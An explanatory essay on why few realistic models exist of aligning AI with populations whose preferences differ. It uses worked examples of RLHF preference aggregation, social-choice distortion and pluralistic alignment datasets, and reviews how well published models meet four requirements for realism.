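# Why realistic models of AI alignment in societies with differing values are scarce

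## The question and the parts of a model that could answer it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. People disagree about what an AI system should tell them, what it should refuse to do, and whom it should favour when two users want different things, but definitions of alignment tend to be worded as if there were one set of human preferences. A heterogeneous society is a population whose members differ in what they want from AI systems, either in direction (one person wants blunt answers, another gentle ones) or in strength (both want blunt answers, but only one cares much). Researchers who study alignment with such a society build formal models, in which they specify who wants what and how the AI systems behave, then work out what follows. Most of these models contain a few invented people or groups, and few start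 from preferences that real people are likely to have.

On 2 March 2023 Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, posted a question on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He asked whether anyone had done serious game-theoretic modelling of alignment among many different AI systems, billions of individuals and millions of groups, all with their own values and goals. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Miller wanted to know whether all these parties could plausibly reach a "Pareto-efficient equilibrium", roughly a state in which nobody would gain by changing course alone and nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Failing that, he asked for a proof that no such state exists.

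The question drew two comments, one of which was Miller's own thank-you. In the other, a commenter named Michael pointed to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict among AI systems, and to the related Cooperative AI Foundation. He guessed that such work often deals with a small number of groups, though it might generalise. He knew of no concrete, realistic models that try to capture people's likely preferences, but he said that this was not his area, that he was not well informed, and that he would not be surprised if such models existed.

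An outsider's impression is weak evidence about a whole field, but other sources suggest the same thing. The Center's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), is about preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems. This is a related problem, but one could solve it without learning what the people behind the systems want. Almost three years after Miller's post, the AI researcher Beren Millidge still called the case of many competing AI systems "fairly underexplored" in the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). Millidge argued that people at least know what the task is when there is a single dominant system.

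### Alignment with which humans

Miller had made the complaint behind his question six months earlier, in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022). He wrote that alignment researchers often seem to picture either a single user, such as the lone passenger of a self-driving car, or the whole of humanity, which the AI system should not wipe out. Neither picture involves much disagreement, because a single user has nobody to disagree with and nearly everyone agrees that humanity should survive.

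Most uses of AI fall somewhere in between. One of Miller's examples is a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Another is a system that gives tactical advice to an army platoon. The lieutenant and the sergeants broadly want victory and survival but also have their own careers to consider, and the ordinary soldiers have their own agendas. The other parties include a few hundred enemy soldiers and a few thousand civilians on the battlefield, and the off-site procurement office that bought the system. Miller noted that social scientists and biologists often model such conflicts as games, which become complicated very quickly once many players can form factions and change sides.

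Several readers thought Miller was overstating this. One replied that some improvements to the world would please almost everyone; for example, an aligned AI system should save a person dying of cancer. Miller answered that governments will not even put serious money into longevity research, and that billions of people regard mortality as natural and good. But he also granted that people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault, and assault as worse than theft. Both sides therefore accepted that agreement is broad on some topics and narrow on others, but neither had measurements showing which topics those were or how broad the agreement was.

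Another dispute was about the order of work. A commenter on the original post argued that aligning an AI system with one person is most of the difficulty, so researchers should do that first and then extend it to groups. Miller expected the extension to be the harder step. He said that recommendation engines already learn one person's tastes fairly well, but that no single agent can represent the collective interest of a group whose members' interests conflict. That last claim is too strong, because even when no option is every member's favorite, some options may still be better for the group than others by a stated standard.

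### Ten people and one assistant

Suppose ten people share one AI assistant. When someone describes a worrying symptom, the assistant can give a direct answer, give a cautious answer that sends the person to a doctor, or refuse to answer. Six of the ten people like direct answers, while the other four find them frightening.

| Reply | Utility for each of the six | Utility for each of the four | Average welfare |
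|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Cautious | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one person. The preference distribution is the share of the population that holds each possible set of utilities, so here 60% hold the first set and 40% the second. A policy is the rule the assistant uses to choose its reply, and the choice may be random. If the assistant tosses a coin to choose between the direct and the cautious reply, the six get 5 points each on average and the four get 4.

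Average welfare is the mean utility over everyone, and the cautious reply scores higher on it. This calculation assumes that a point is worth the same to each person, which is contestable. The average also ignores how the points are spread. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one response is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first response.

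An outcome is Pareto-efficient when nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Refusal is not Pareto-efficient, because all ten people gain if the assistant switches to the cautious reply. The direct reply and the cautious reply are both Pareto-efficient. Pareto efficiency is therefore a weak requirement, since a policy of always giving the direct reply meets it even though four of the ten people get nothing.

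An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only their own. If the ten people honestly report their utilities on a scale from 0 to 10, and the assistant gives the reply with the highest total, the cautious reply beats the direct one by 56 to 36. If one of the six exaggerates by reporting 10 for direct and 0 for cautious, the cautious reply still wins by 52 to 40. No individual gains by exaggerating alone, so honest reporting is an equilibrium among individuals.

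Honesty breaks down once people can coordinate. If three of the six agree to exaggerate, the direct reply wins by 48 to 44, and each of the six gets 6 points instead of 4. The four can retaliate by exaggerating too, which puts the cautious reply back ahead by 52 to 48. But if all six then exaggerate, the direct reply wins by 60 to 40 and the four cannot respond. Average welfare has dropped from 5.6 to 3.6. This is a reason to take the "millions of groups" in Miller's question seriously, because a model with only individuals would have predicted honesty.

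The result of that contest is still Pareto-efficient, but some other equilibria are not. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Forum's *Game theory* page describes. Two suspects can each shorten their own sentence by betraying the other, so both do, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet. Whether people and AI systems can reach a Pareto-efficient equilibrium depends on the rules under which they interact.

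### How RLHF turns comparisons into behaviour

Developers of real assistants mostly rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than collecting utilities on a scale from 0 to 10. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a study of people's values and preferences, calls RLHF the dominant paradigm for alignment. It starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model produces two responses to a prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model that gives each response a single score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

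The fitting step needs an assumption about how choices arise from utilities. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If u(A) and u(B) are a person's utilities for responses A and B, then

P(the person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

where e is about 2.718. When the two utilities are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 2 points for A makes it 88%, and a lead of 8 points makes it 99.97%. Only the difference counts, so adding 5 points to both utilities changes nothing. In RLHF the developers do not know anybody's utilities. They put the reward model's scores in their place and adjust the scores until the formula fits the recorded choices as well as it can.

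Suppose the ten people are the annotators and compare only the direct and the cautious reply. Each of the six picks the direct reply 88% of the time, and the four almost never do. Together, the ten choose it in about 53% of comparisons. The reward model gives each reply a single score for everyone, so it reproduces the 53% by scoring the direct reply a little over 0.1 higher. This reverses the ranking by average welfare. The data barely reflect how strongly the four dislike the direct reply, because a preference of 8 points produces nearly the same choices as one of 4 points. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgement.

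Even such a small gap can have a large effect on the assistant's behaviour. In the idealised case, the trained model gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the score and β is a number that grows as the developers weaken the penalty for drifting. If the assistant began at fifty-fifty, it now gives the direct reply 53% of the time when β is 1 and about 91% of the time when β is 20. If it always gave the direct reply, the best achievable average welfare would be 1.6 times the actual average. Theorists call this ratio distortion.

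### Four parts of a realistic model

The example is a toy model because its ten people and their utilities are invented. A realistic model, one that could answer Miller's question for an actual society, needs four parts.

The first part is a preference distribution estimated from real people in a defined population. The 60% and 40%, and the strength of each preference, would have to come from a survey or recorded choices. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* provides relevant evidence, using open-ended data instead of pairwise comparisons. According to the study, people define even truthfulness, which seems like a shared value, in conflicting ways, and they openly disagree about how human-like a model should be and how strict its guardrails should be. The study provides evidence about what people want, but no game or other account of what happens when an AI system tries to serve all those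 wants.

A model also needs a description of how the AI systems behave. The assistant in the example adds up numbers and acts on the total, while a real system has a policy that training has shaped imperfectly, and there may be many systems with different owners. Game theory has entered alignment research mainly through this part of the model. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that two-player games are the most common formalisation of alignment problems. The players are often two versions of a chatbot, though readers could easily mistake them for two people in conflict. In the basic version of the game, the players are candidate policies for the same language model, and each aims to produce the response that people would prefer. The population's preferences enter only as the probability, for each pair of responses, that one is preferred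 to the other.

Then there is the link between people and outcomes, which can be a rule or a game. A rule takes everyone's utilities and combines them into one quantity for the AI system to maximise, such as average welfare. In a game the people, and perhaps the AI systems, make choices of their own. Cai and colleagues write the general case with n players. Player i has a set of possible strategies and a utility Uᵢ that depends on what all the players do, and the strategies s* form an equilibrium if

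Uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ Uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative sᵢ

where s₋ᵢ* stands for the strategies of everyone else. Nothing in this definition limits n to two or three. The work lies in filling in eight billion utility functions, or finding a defensible way to do with fewer. The choice between a rule and a game also matters for the result: the assistant with the ten users followed a rule that maximises average welfare, and it stopped doing so once people could organise and misreport.

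The last part is a test against data that the researchers did not use to build the model. For example, the model might predict how a new sample of people will choose between two replies, or how many will exaggerate their preferences once they learn how the assistant counts them. Someone then has to compare the prediction with what people do. Even a detailed model needs this test. Cai and colleagues describe many simulated societies of AI agents as rich in behaviour but "mechanistically shallow", so an observer sees cooperation or conflict emerge but learns little about why.

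A model can be realistic in one of these parts and a toy in another. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use real human preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, language model responses and trolley problems (dilemmas about whom to save when not everyone can be saved). Their theory is deliberately simple: every option is a list of features, each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, and the AI system chooses between two options at a time. This simplicity lets them prove, for example, that nobody gains by lying if people vote separately on each choice and the system counts only which side they take, not how strongly they feel. Among the ten users of the assistant, a majority vote of this kind would pick the direct reply over the cautious one, so removing the incentive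 to lie would lower average welfare. The researchers also check the weighted-sum assumption against their data. Their model includes many people with real preferences but only one AI system, whereas Miller had asked about many systems.

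## What separates a toy model from a realistic one

People who call an alignment model a toy may mean that it is simple, that it is abstract, or that somebody made up its preferences. These are separate properties. The model of Wojtowicz and colleagues is simple, but its preferences come from real people. A simulated town of ten thousand chatbot characters, each with a biography and a job, would be complex and still have invented preferences.

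An abstract model has results that hold whatever people want. For example, nobody gains by lying in a majority vote between two replies, whether the voters are the ten people with the shared assistant or the whole population of Brazil. A researcher can prove this without asking any of them what they want. But to learn how often a majority vote would choose the reply that is worse for Brazilians on average, and how much worse, someone has to find out what Brazilians want.

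The term "toy model" is most useful when reserved for deliberately simple models with stipulated preferences. A realistic model needs measured preferences and tested predictions. Many published models are neither toy nor realistic. Some use real preferences but leave their predictions untested, and others consist of proofs about all possible preferences, with no reference to a particular population.

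### What an invented case can establish

The philosophers of science Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann defend toy models in *Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018). They describe these models as extremely simple and strongly idealised, leaving out most causes and distorting some of the others. An embedded toy model belongs to a well-confirmed theory, as a model of one planet circling the sun belongs to Newtonian mechanics. An autonomous toy model has no such theory behind it. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, two kinds of agents live on a checkerboard and move when too few of their neighbours are of their own kind. The board separates into blocks even if every agent would be content in a mixed neighbourhood. The three philosophers argue that embedded models can give an understanding of how something actually comes about, and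 autonomous ones of how it could come about.

By this standard, toy models of alignment with a divided society are autonomous, because the Bradley-Terry model is a convenient assumption about how people choose, and no confirmed theory predicts what share of a population will prefer each reply. The example of the ten people therefore shows how RLHF could rank a worse reply above a better one, but it isn't evidence that this happens with any real assistant.

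In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden examined how anyone can draw a conclusion about the real world from such a model. Besides Schelling's checkerboard, he discussed George Akerlof's market for used cars, where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so sellers withdraw the good ones. Sugden argued that a modeller builds an imaginary world rather than a simplified copy of the real one. If a cause produces a pattern in the imaginary world, and the real world shows a similar pattern, readers may infer that it has a similar cause. The inference is inductive, and its strength depends on how credible the imaginary world is. Sugden compared this credibility to that of a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but could have existed.

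The ten people are credible as characters, since some patients do want blunt answers and others find them frightening. Their proportions are harder to judge, and the result depends on them. If the utilities stay the same and the share of people who prefer direct replies falls below about 57%, annotators choose the cautious reply more often than not, and RLHF ranks the two replies correctly. RLHF is also right if the share is above 80%, because the direct reply then has the higher average welfare. It ranks the replies in the wrong order only between those two figures. The error also depends on how strongly people feel. With a 60/40 split, it disappears once the four who prefer the cautious reply value it at less than 3 points instead of 8. It would take a survey to find out whether the patients of any real country fall inside this range.

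### A population of conflicting goals

The model in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) comes closer than most to the society Miller asked about. It can contain any number of agents (people and AI systems) and any number of problem areas (topics). An agent holds at most one goal in each problem area. Each pair of goals has a conflict value from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). Misalignment is the probability that two different agents drawn at random hold incompatible goals.

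When all the goals exclude one another, only the sizes of the groups matter. If n₁ agents hold one goal, n₂ hold another, and n is the total, then

misalignment = 2 × n₁ × n₂ / (n × (n − 1))

The factor of 2 is there because either agent may come first. In a large population with a 60/40 split, the result is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. For ten people split six to four, it is 48/90, or about 0.53, because nobody can be paired with themselves. An even split gives the highest score, which in a large population approaches 0.5 for two goals, 0.67 for three, and (k − 1)/k for k goals.

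The full model also gives each agent a weight between 0 and 1 for how much they care about each problem area. The conflict between two agents is multiplied by √(w₁ × w₂), the geometric mean of their weights. Suppose the 60% have a weight of 0.25 and the 40% a weight of 1. The multiplier for every conflicting pair is then 0.5, and misalignment falls from 0.48 to 0.24. The overall score is the average across problem areas, so two agents can agree in one area and conflict in another.

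The formula works for any population, so whether a model built on it is a toy depends on where the numbers come from. In most of the simulations, a program assigns goals at random. Kierans and colleagues report that the score stabilizes as the population grows, and take this as a sign that misalignment becomes more predictable in large systems. But the score stabilizes because the goals are assigned at random, which is not how real people come to have theirs. If a thousand agents each pick one of three goals at random, the three groups will be nearly equal in size and the score will be close to 0.67.

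The first of two case studies concerns a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. When the customer buys groceries, every conflict value is 0.1. When browsing household goods late at night, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases (weight 0.6), while the retailer wants to clear its stock (0.7) and the recommender system maximises the value of the basket (1.0). The conflict between the customer's goal and the recommender's is then 0.9. Misalignment is 0.09 for groceries, 0.42 for household goods, and 0.26 overall. Kierans and colleagues give no source for the weights or the conflict values, so the scores reflect their own judgment that impulse buying is where the interests diverge.

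The other case study is partly based on data from CARLA, a driving simulator. In its scenario, an autonomous vehicle suddenly meets a pedestrian. The problem areas are eight events that CARLA penalises, such as collisions and running a red light. The vehicle's weights come from CARLA's penalty coefficients, which reflect how the simulator's designers grade driving. The researchers estimated the pedestrian's weights themselves, for example 0.99 for not being hit and 0.01 for the vehicle keeping an appropriate speed. They also assumed that the vehicle and pedestrian might disagree about how to avoid each event. Even with complete conflict in every area, misalignment stays low, at about 0.11 for an even mix of vehicles and pedestrians, compared with 0.5 if every weight were 1. This main finding depends on the estimated pedestrian weights, which a survey of pedestrians could have supplied.

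The model also has a limitation that better data would not fix. Every agent has the same chance of being drawn, whether it is a person or an AI system that a whole city uses. If 999 people agree completely and one AI system has a goal that conflicts with all of theirs, the formula gives a misalignment of 0.002, close to perfect alignment. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out differences in power, and they advise keeping the chances equal for fairness. But an AI system's goals matter because of what it can do to people. The model doesn't represent that power, so it can count conflicts but can't predict who will get their way.

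### Simulated users and whole countries

Most of the recent work with real or simulated preferences belongs to a field called pluralistic alignment, which tries to make language models reflect differing values instead of an average. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says that research on personalised alignment "relies heavily on user simulation" because feedback from real users is hard to collect at scale. In one dataset it describes, each of about 65,000 instructions comes with three machine-written responses that differ in style and values. In another, simulated users rank the responses. The survey also describes an important exception, the PRISM dataset, which records 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people across 75 countries, along with each person's profile and ratings. It does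 not estimate what share of the field uses simulated users.

A more recent review, Wu and Bodhwani's *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), covered 70 works available by 14 October 2026. Only 29 of them both state what the AI system should do with disagreement and name an empirical group of people whose judgments define success. Some of the other 41 model individuals, online communities or statistical clusters rather than invented people, but the reviewers did not count these as defined populations. The reviewers also insist that a plausible synthetic persona is not equivalent to a respondent from a sample, and that writing many different personas does not show how common each kind of person is.

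Of the 29 works that named a population, 14 used countries or regions. Some researchers steer a language model towards a country's typical values, which leaves out everyone in the country who disagrees. Others try to reproduce the spread of answers within the country, so that if 30% of respondents chose an answer, the model should choose it about 30% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani counted 17 uses of a country or region as the standard, since a paper can count more than once, and 10 of these aimed to match the spread. Most of these uses therefore account for disagreement within a country. These figures are a rough guide, because a single reviewer did the coding and the 70 works do not cover the whole field.

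A model can match a country's overall answers perfectly and still make large errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani describe a hypothetical country with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups correctly predicts that half the country prefers A, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

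Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, show how the country approach works in practice. They used 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's international opinion surveys, one of which asks whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. The data give the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. They treated each country as one user group and trained a language model to score the possible answers. For each group, a small separate model predicted how the group would answer and rewarded the language model for coming close to that prediction. A central server then combined the groups' rewards, using the average, the lowest, the highest, or a mixture that favoured groups the language model had matched poorly so far.

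These preferences start from real people, which is a clear improvement on random goals. But when the server takes the plain average, a country of one million people counts as much as a country of a hundred million, so the result describes a society whose members are countries. The language model also gives one set of scores for everyone. If one country splits 80/20 and another splits 20/80, the compromise is 50/50, which doesn't match either country.

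Sometimes the groups are coarse and there are only a few of them. Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* that the developers of one well-known method tested it on only four demographic groups. They say the field's successes so far have come from constrained settings.

One comparison suggests that it matters in practice whether the people are real. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) generated training data from answers to the Integrated Values Surveys, a large international study of values, and in the same way from about 1,300 invented personas connected with India. They then trained the same language model on equal amounts of each. On a test of cultural values, the survey-based data cut the average error by 18.1%, compared with 7% for the invented personas. This is one comparison for one country, and a language model wrote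 the responses in both cases. Still, the difference is large given that the only change was to start from real people's survey answers.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used real raters and compared ways of handling their disagreements. Keeping those disagreements in the training data reduced toxic output about 53% more than replacing them with a majority vote.

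### Three older models built on real judgments

Models with measured preferences are older than chat assistants. Three examples from 2018 to 2020 are dated, but they show what conditions make such a model feasible.

In a kidney exchange, patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) asked people online which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems. Each of these had two possible values, which made eight kinds of patient. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers and used the resulting weights to break ties.

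That procedure produced a single set of weights for all the respondents, as RLHF does. Rachel Freedman's *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) instead estimates a distribution of preferences, and its algorithm draws from that distribution to set the patients' weights. A minority view then determines some of the matches rather than none.

The most practical of these projects was *WeBuildAI* (2019), by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues. They worked with a nonprofit that has to decide which groups, such as food pantries, get each food donation it delivers. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a small model of their own priorities, such as how to trade travel time against local poverty, either by comparing cases or by writing rules. For each donation, every person's model ranked the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings by a vote.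 The participants could inspect their models and say whether the models represented them, which nobody can do for a random goal.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) was by far the largest of these studies. It used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom an autonomous car should spare when it cannot save everyone. About 1.3 million people had made choices there, typically around 14 each. The researchers fitted a set of weights to each person's choices, then averaged them into a single model that could make quick decisions. The averaging discards most of the information about who disagrees with whom. The sample is enormous, but it isn't representative of any country because people chose to visit the website.

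All three projects involved few options. Eight kinds of patient allow only 28 pairwise comparisons, and a short list of features describes every food delivery. The type of decision was also fixed in advance, so people could judge the same kind of choice the algorithm would later make. It was clear who was affected in the food donation project and, to some extent, in the kidney project. A general-purpose assistant has none of these advantages. It can give unlimited replies to unlimited requests, and the people affected include many who never use it.

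### How the models score

The table compares six of these models on the four parts a realistic model needs. The weighted-features model is by Wojtowicz and colleagues.

| Model | Source of preferences | What the AI system does | Link from people to outcome | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment score | Random or assumed goals | Holds a goal, like any other agent | None; it counts conflicts | None against people's behaviour |
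| Countries as groups | Opinion surveys | Scores possible answers | Combined country rewards | Comparison with predicted answers |
| Weighted features | Recorded human choices | Chooses between two options | Votes on each choice | Check of the weighted-sum assumption |
| Kidney exchange | Choices between patients | Matches patients and donors | Fitted weights | Simulated exchanges |
| Food donations | Models built by those involved | Ranks recipients | Vote among the models | Past donations |
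| Moral Machine voters | Choices of website visitors | Decides whom to spare | Averaged weights | Comparison with individual models |

Five of the six models take their preferences from people, so the claim that nobody models real preferences is false. The six are not a random sample, so they do not show how common such models are. The models are weaker in the columns on the right. The tests mostly check whether a model behaves as its builders intended, and hardly address what new people will do once the system is in use.

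None of the six has the combination in Miller's question: measured preferences, together with several AI systems and people who adjust their behaviour to one another. The misalignment score allows for many AI systems, but nobody in it makes a choice. In the other five, a single system or rule serves everyone.

### The case for toy models, and a reply

A theorist could answer that toy models are the right tool for much of this work, partly because a single invented case can refute a general claim. The example of the ten people and their assistant, though invented, refutes the claim that RLHF always favours the reply with the highest average welfare.

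Toy models are also transparent. A reader can recompute every number in the example and see that the reversal happens only if the share is between 57% and 80%. With a trained language model and a million survey answers, it can be hard to tell which of many design decisions produced a result.

Theorists can also often prove results that hold for every possible preference distribution. Such a result applies to the real society without anyone having to measure its preferences, and it still holds when people change their minds. An estimated distribution, by contrast, may be biased or out of date.

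This last argument is the most ambitious, but it is only partly right. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) review work on voting rules and other collective decisions, where such guarantees have a long history. They note that the guarantees are typically worst-case and ignore how real preferences are distributed. As a result, the guarantees can rule out methods that would do well on realistic data.

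The ten-person example can be extended to a developer who must choose one reply for a whole society without knowing what share of people prefer direct answers. If the assistant is always cautious, the worst case is a society where everybody likes directness, because people get 4 points when they could have had 6, a distortion of 1.5. If it is always direct, the worst case is a society where everybody finds directness frightening. People there get 0 points when they could have had 8, so the distortion is infinite. A developer who goes by the worst case will therefore choose caution. That analysis is correct, but it recommends the worse reply in a society where 90% of people prefer direct answers, since the direct reply gives an average welfare of 5.4 there and the cautious one 4.4.

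According to An and Du, the guarantees can also be too optimistic, since a method may fail badly when conditions shift or people respond strategically. A theorem may cover every preference distribution and still depend on an assumption about behaviour. If it assumes that people act alone, for example, it does not apply to the three users who agreed to exaggerate.

A toy model with invented preferences can show that a problem can occur or that a method can fail, but not how common the problem is, how serious it is, or which of two imperfect methods a particular society should use. Developers have to judge all three whenever they choose how to combine feedback.

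### Why researchers seldom build realistic ones

Cost is the best-documented reason that realistic models are scarce. Xie and colleagues attribute the reliance on simulated users to the difficulty of getting feedback from real ones. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that having AI systems label comparisons is cheaper than asking people, but warn that it can leave some people's preferences poorly represented. As a compromise, they used human labels for 20% of comparisons, giving priority to a designated group and to poorly represented individuals. This closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on AI-generated labels alone and training on the true labels.

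Cost can't be the only reason realistic models are scarce, since the Moral Machine collected choices from more than a million people and the Pew surveys already exist. A harder problem is that existing data seldom fit the models. A survey may record what people think of Germany's influence in the European Union, but a model needs data on what they want an assistant to tell them about it and how much they care.

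Mathematical convenience probably matters too. Cai and colleagues observe that work on learning from preferences has stronger formal guarantees than many studies of social interaction and simulation. It is plausible, but only a guess, that researchers who want to publish theorems choose two-player games for this reason.

Companies may have their own reasons to leave disagreement out. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that AI systems are usually deployed for scale, consistency and ease of use, and that these aims tend to reward a single coherent pattern of responses. If so, a company that wants one product for everybody has little use for detailed information about how its users differ. The argument does not include a measurement of these incentives.

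Academic career incentives may help explain why realistic models are scarce, but this is the least documented explanation. A new training method with better benchmark scores can become a conference paper within months, while a representative survey takes money, ethical approval and skills that few machine-learning groups have. Researchers who want to solve alignment with one person first also have little reason to model a million people. Both explanations are conjecture. Testing them would require evidence on budgets, rejected papers and researchers' reasons for choosing their projects, but reviews of the field describe published papers.

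## What pairwise comparisons reveal about a divided population

Companies that train assistants already hold large collections of human comparisons, but the usual kind of data does not reveal the preference distribution. A typical RLHF dataset does not link the records that come from the same person, so very different populations can produce the same records. In statistical terms, the preference distribution is not identifiable from anonymous choices between two responses, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

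### Three populations that answer 50/50

Suppose many people choose between response A and response B, and the choices split evenly. Everyone may see little difference between the two and vary in which one they choose, or half may firmly prefer A and the other half B. A developer would want to treat these cases differently, because either response will do for people who are nearly indifferent, while a divided population needs separate responses or a compromise.

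Asking everyone to make the same comparison twice distinguishes waverers from members of opposing camps, as long as the second answer doesn't depend on the first. Waverers repeat their answer 50% of the time, while camp members nearly always do.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third population, people who would answer "neither" if they could but pick at random because that option isn't offered.

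| Population | Two different people agree | One person agrees with themselves | Pick "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waverers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| People who want neither | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking people the same comparison repeatedly can identify the camps that favor each option, but it cannot distinguish people who waver between the options from people who want neither. The form needs a "neither" option to tell those two groups apart.

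Uneven results are just as ambiguous. If A gets 70% of the answers, perhaps everyone picks A 70% of the time, or perhaps 70% of people are firmly for A and 30% firmly for B. It is also possible that 40% are firmly for A and the other 60% want neither and toss a coin. Saravanan and colleagues describe the whole range of possibilities with three numbers. Let μ be A's share of the answers minus B's, here 0.4. Let α be the share of answers that would be "neither" if people could give that answer. Finally, score each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, take every person's average score over many repeats, and let τ be the variance of those averages across people. Anonymous answers fix μ exactly, but every combination that satisfies

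α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

fits them equally well. Repeats then determine τ through a simple identity: the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, equals τ/2. For the two firm camps this is 50% minus 0%, so τ is 1, its highest possible value.

If two populations produce the same anonymous answers, any test to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Saravanan and colleagues also simulated questions that called for one of three reactions: averaging out noise, personalising the reply, or asking the user for more information. A method with only anonymous answers did about as well as chance, and only the combination of repeats and a "neither" option recovered all three reactions. The data were synthetic and generated from the proofs, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show which kind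 of disagreement is common.

Sorting questions this way could require a lot of data. Under the paper's formula, about 15,000 pairs of repeated answers are enough to sort a single question correctly with 95% confidence when the true values lie 0.1 away from the cut-offs. Fewer would often do, since the formula gives a number that is guaranteed to be enough, but an assistant is asked millions of different questions.

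### A majority for the worse option

People can choose A over B every time and still gain very little from getting A. Average welfare depends on how much they gain, so knowing that their views are firm is not enough to determine it.

To see the problem, put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and add a parameter b to the Bradley-Terry model for how sharply choices respond to utility:

P(the person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(u(A) − u(B))))

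Someone who values A 0.1 more than B picks A 73% of the time when b is 10 and 99% of the time when b is 50. In a lopsided population, a majority slightly prefers A and a minority greatly prefers B.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Picks A when b = 10 | Picks A when b = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 0.6 | 0.5 | 73% | 99% |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 | About 0% | About 0% |
| Whole population | 0.36 | 0.70 | 44% | 60% |

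B gives almost twice the average welfare of A. RLHF gives the higher score to whichever response wins more comparisons, so it favours B when b is 10 and A when b is 50, switching when b is about 16. If the assistant always gives A, the distortion is 0.70/0.36, or 1.94.

More consistent annotators lead to a worse result because their choices show less about how strong their preferences are. When b is 10, the 60% often pick B by mistake, which shows how little is at stake for them. When b is 50, they rarely do, so their mild preference looks the same as a strong one.

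A population of identical people who all value A about 0.008 more than B would also choose A in 60% of comparisons, and for them A is the right choice. Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish this population from the lopsided one, because the identical people would contradict themselves almost half the time. But it would not distinguish the lopsided population from its mirror image, in which 60% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while 40% value A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. In both, A wins about 60% of comparisons and people repeat their answers about 99% of the time. In the mirror image, though, average welfare is 0.80 under A and only 0.24 under B.

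### How often one would have to ask

More repeats eventually solve the problem, and the second paper, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026), establishes how many are needed. It assumes that a researcher wants to rank several options by average utility and can ask each person to compare the same pair d times. It proves that d has to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options, and that this is also enough. Shrinking the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore requires about as many extra repeats as shrinking it from 0.01 to 0.001.

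The proof that fewer repeats are not enough depends on what a few answers per person can reveal. Let p be the chance that a given person picks A. With d answers per person, the data can reveal only the population averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations for which all these averages match, although one gains more from A and the other from B. With a single answer per person, only the average of p has to match, so the lopsided population is easy to confuse with the identical people.

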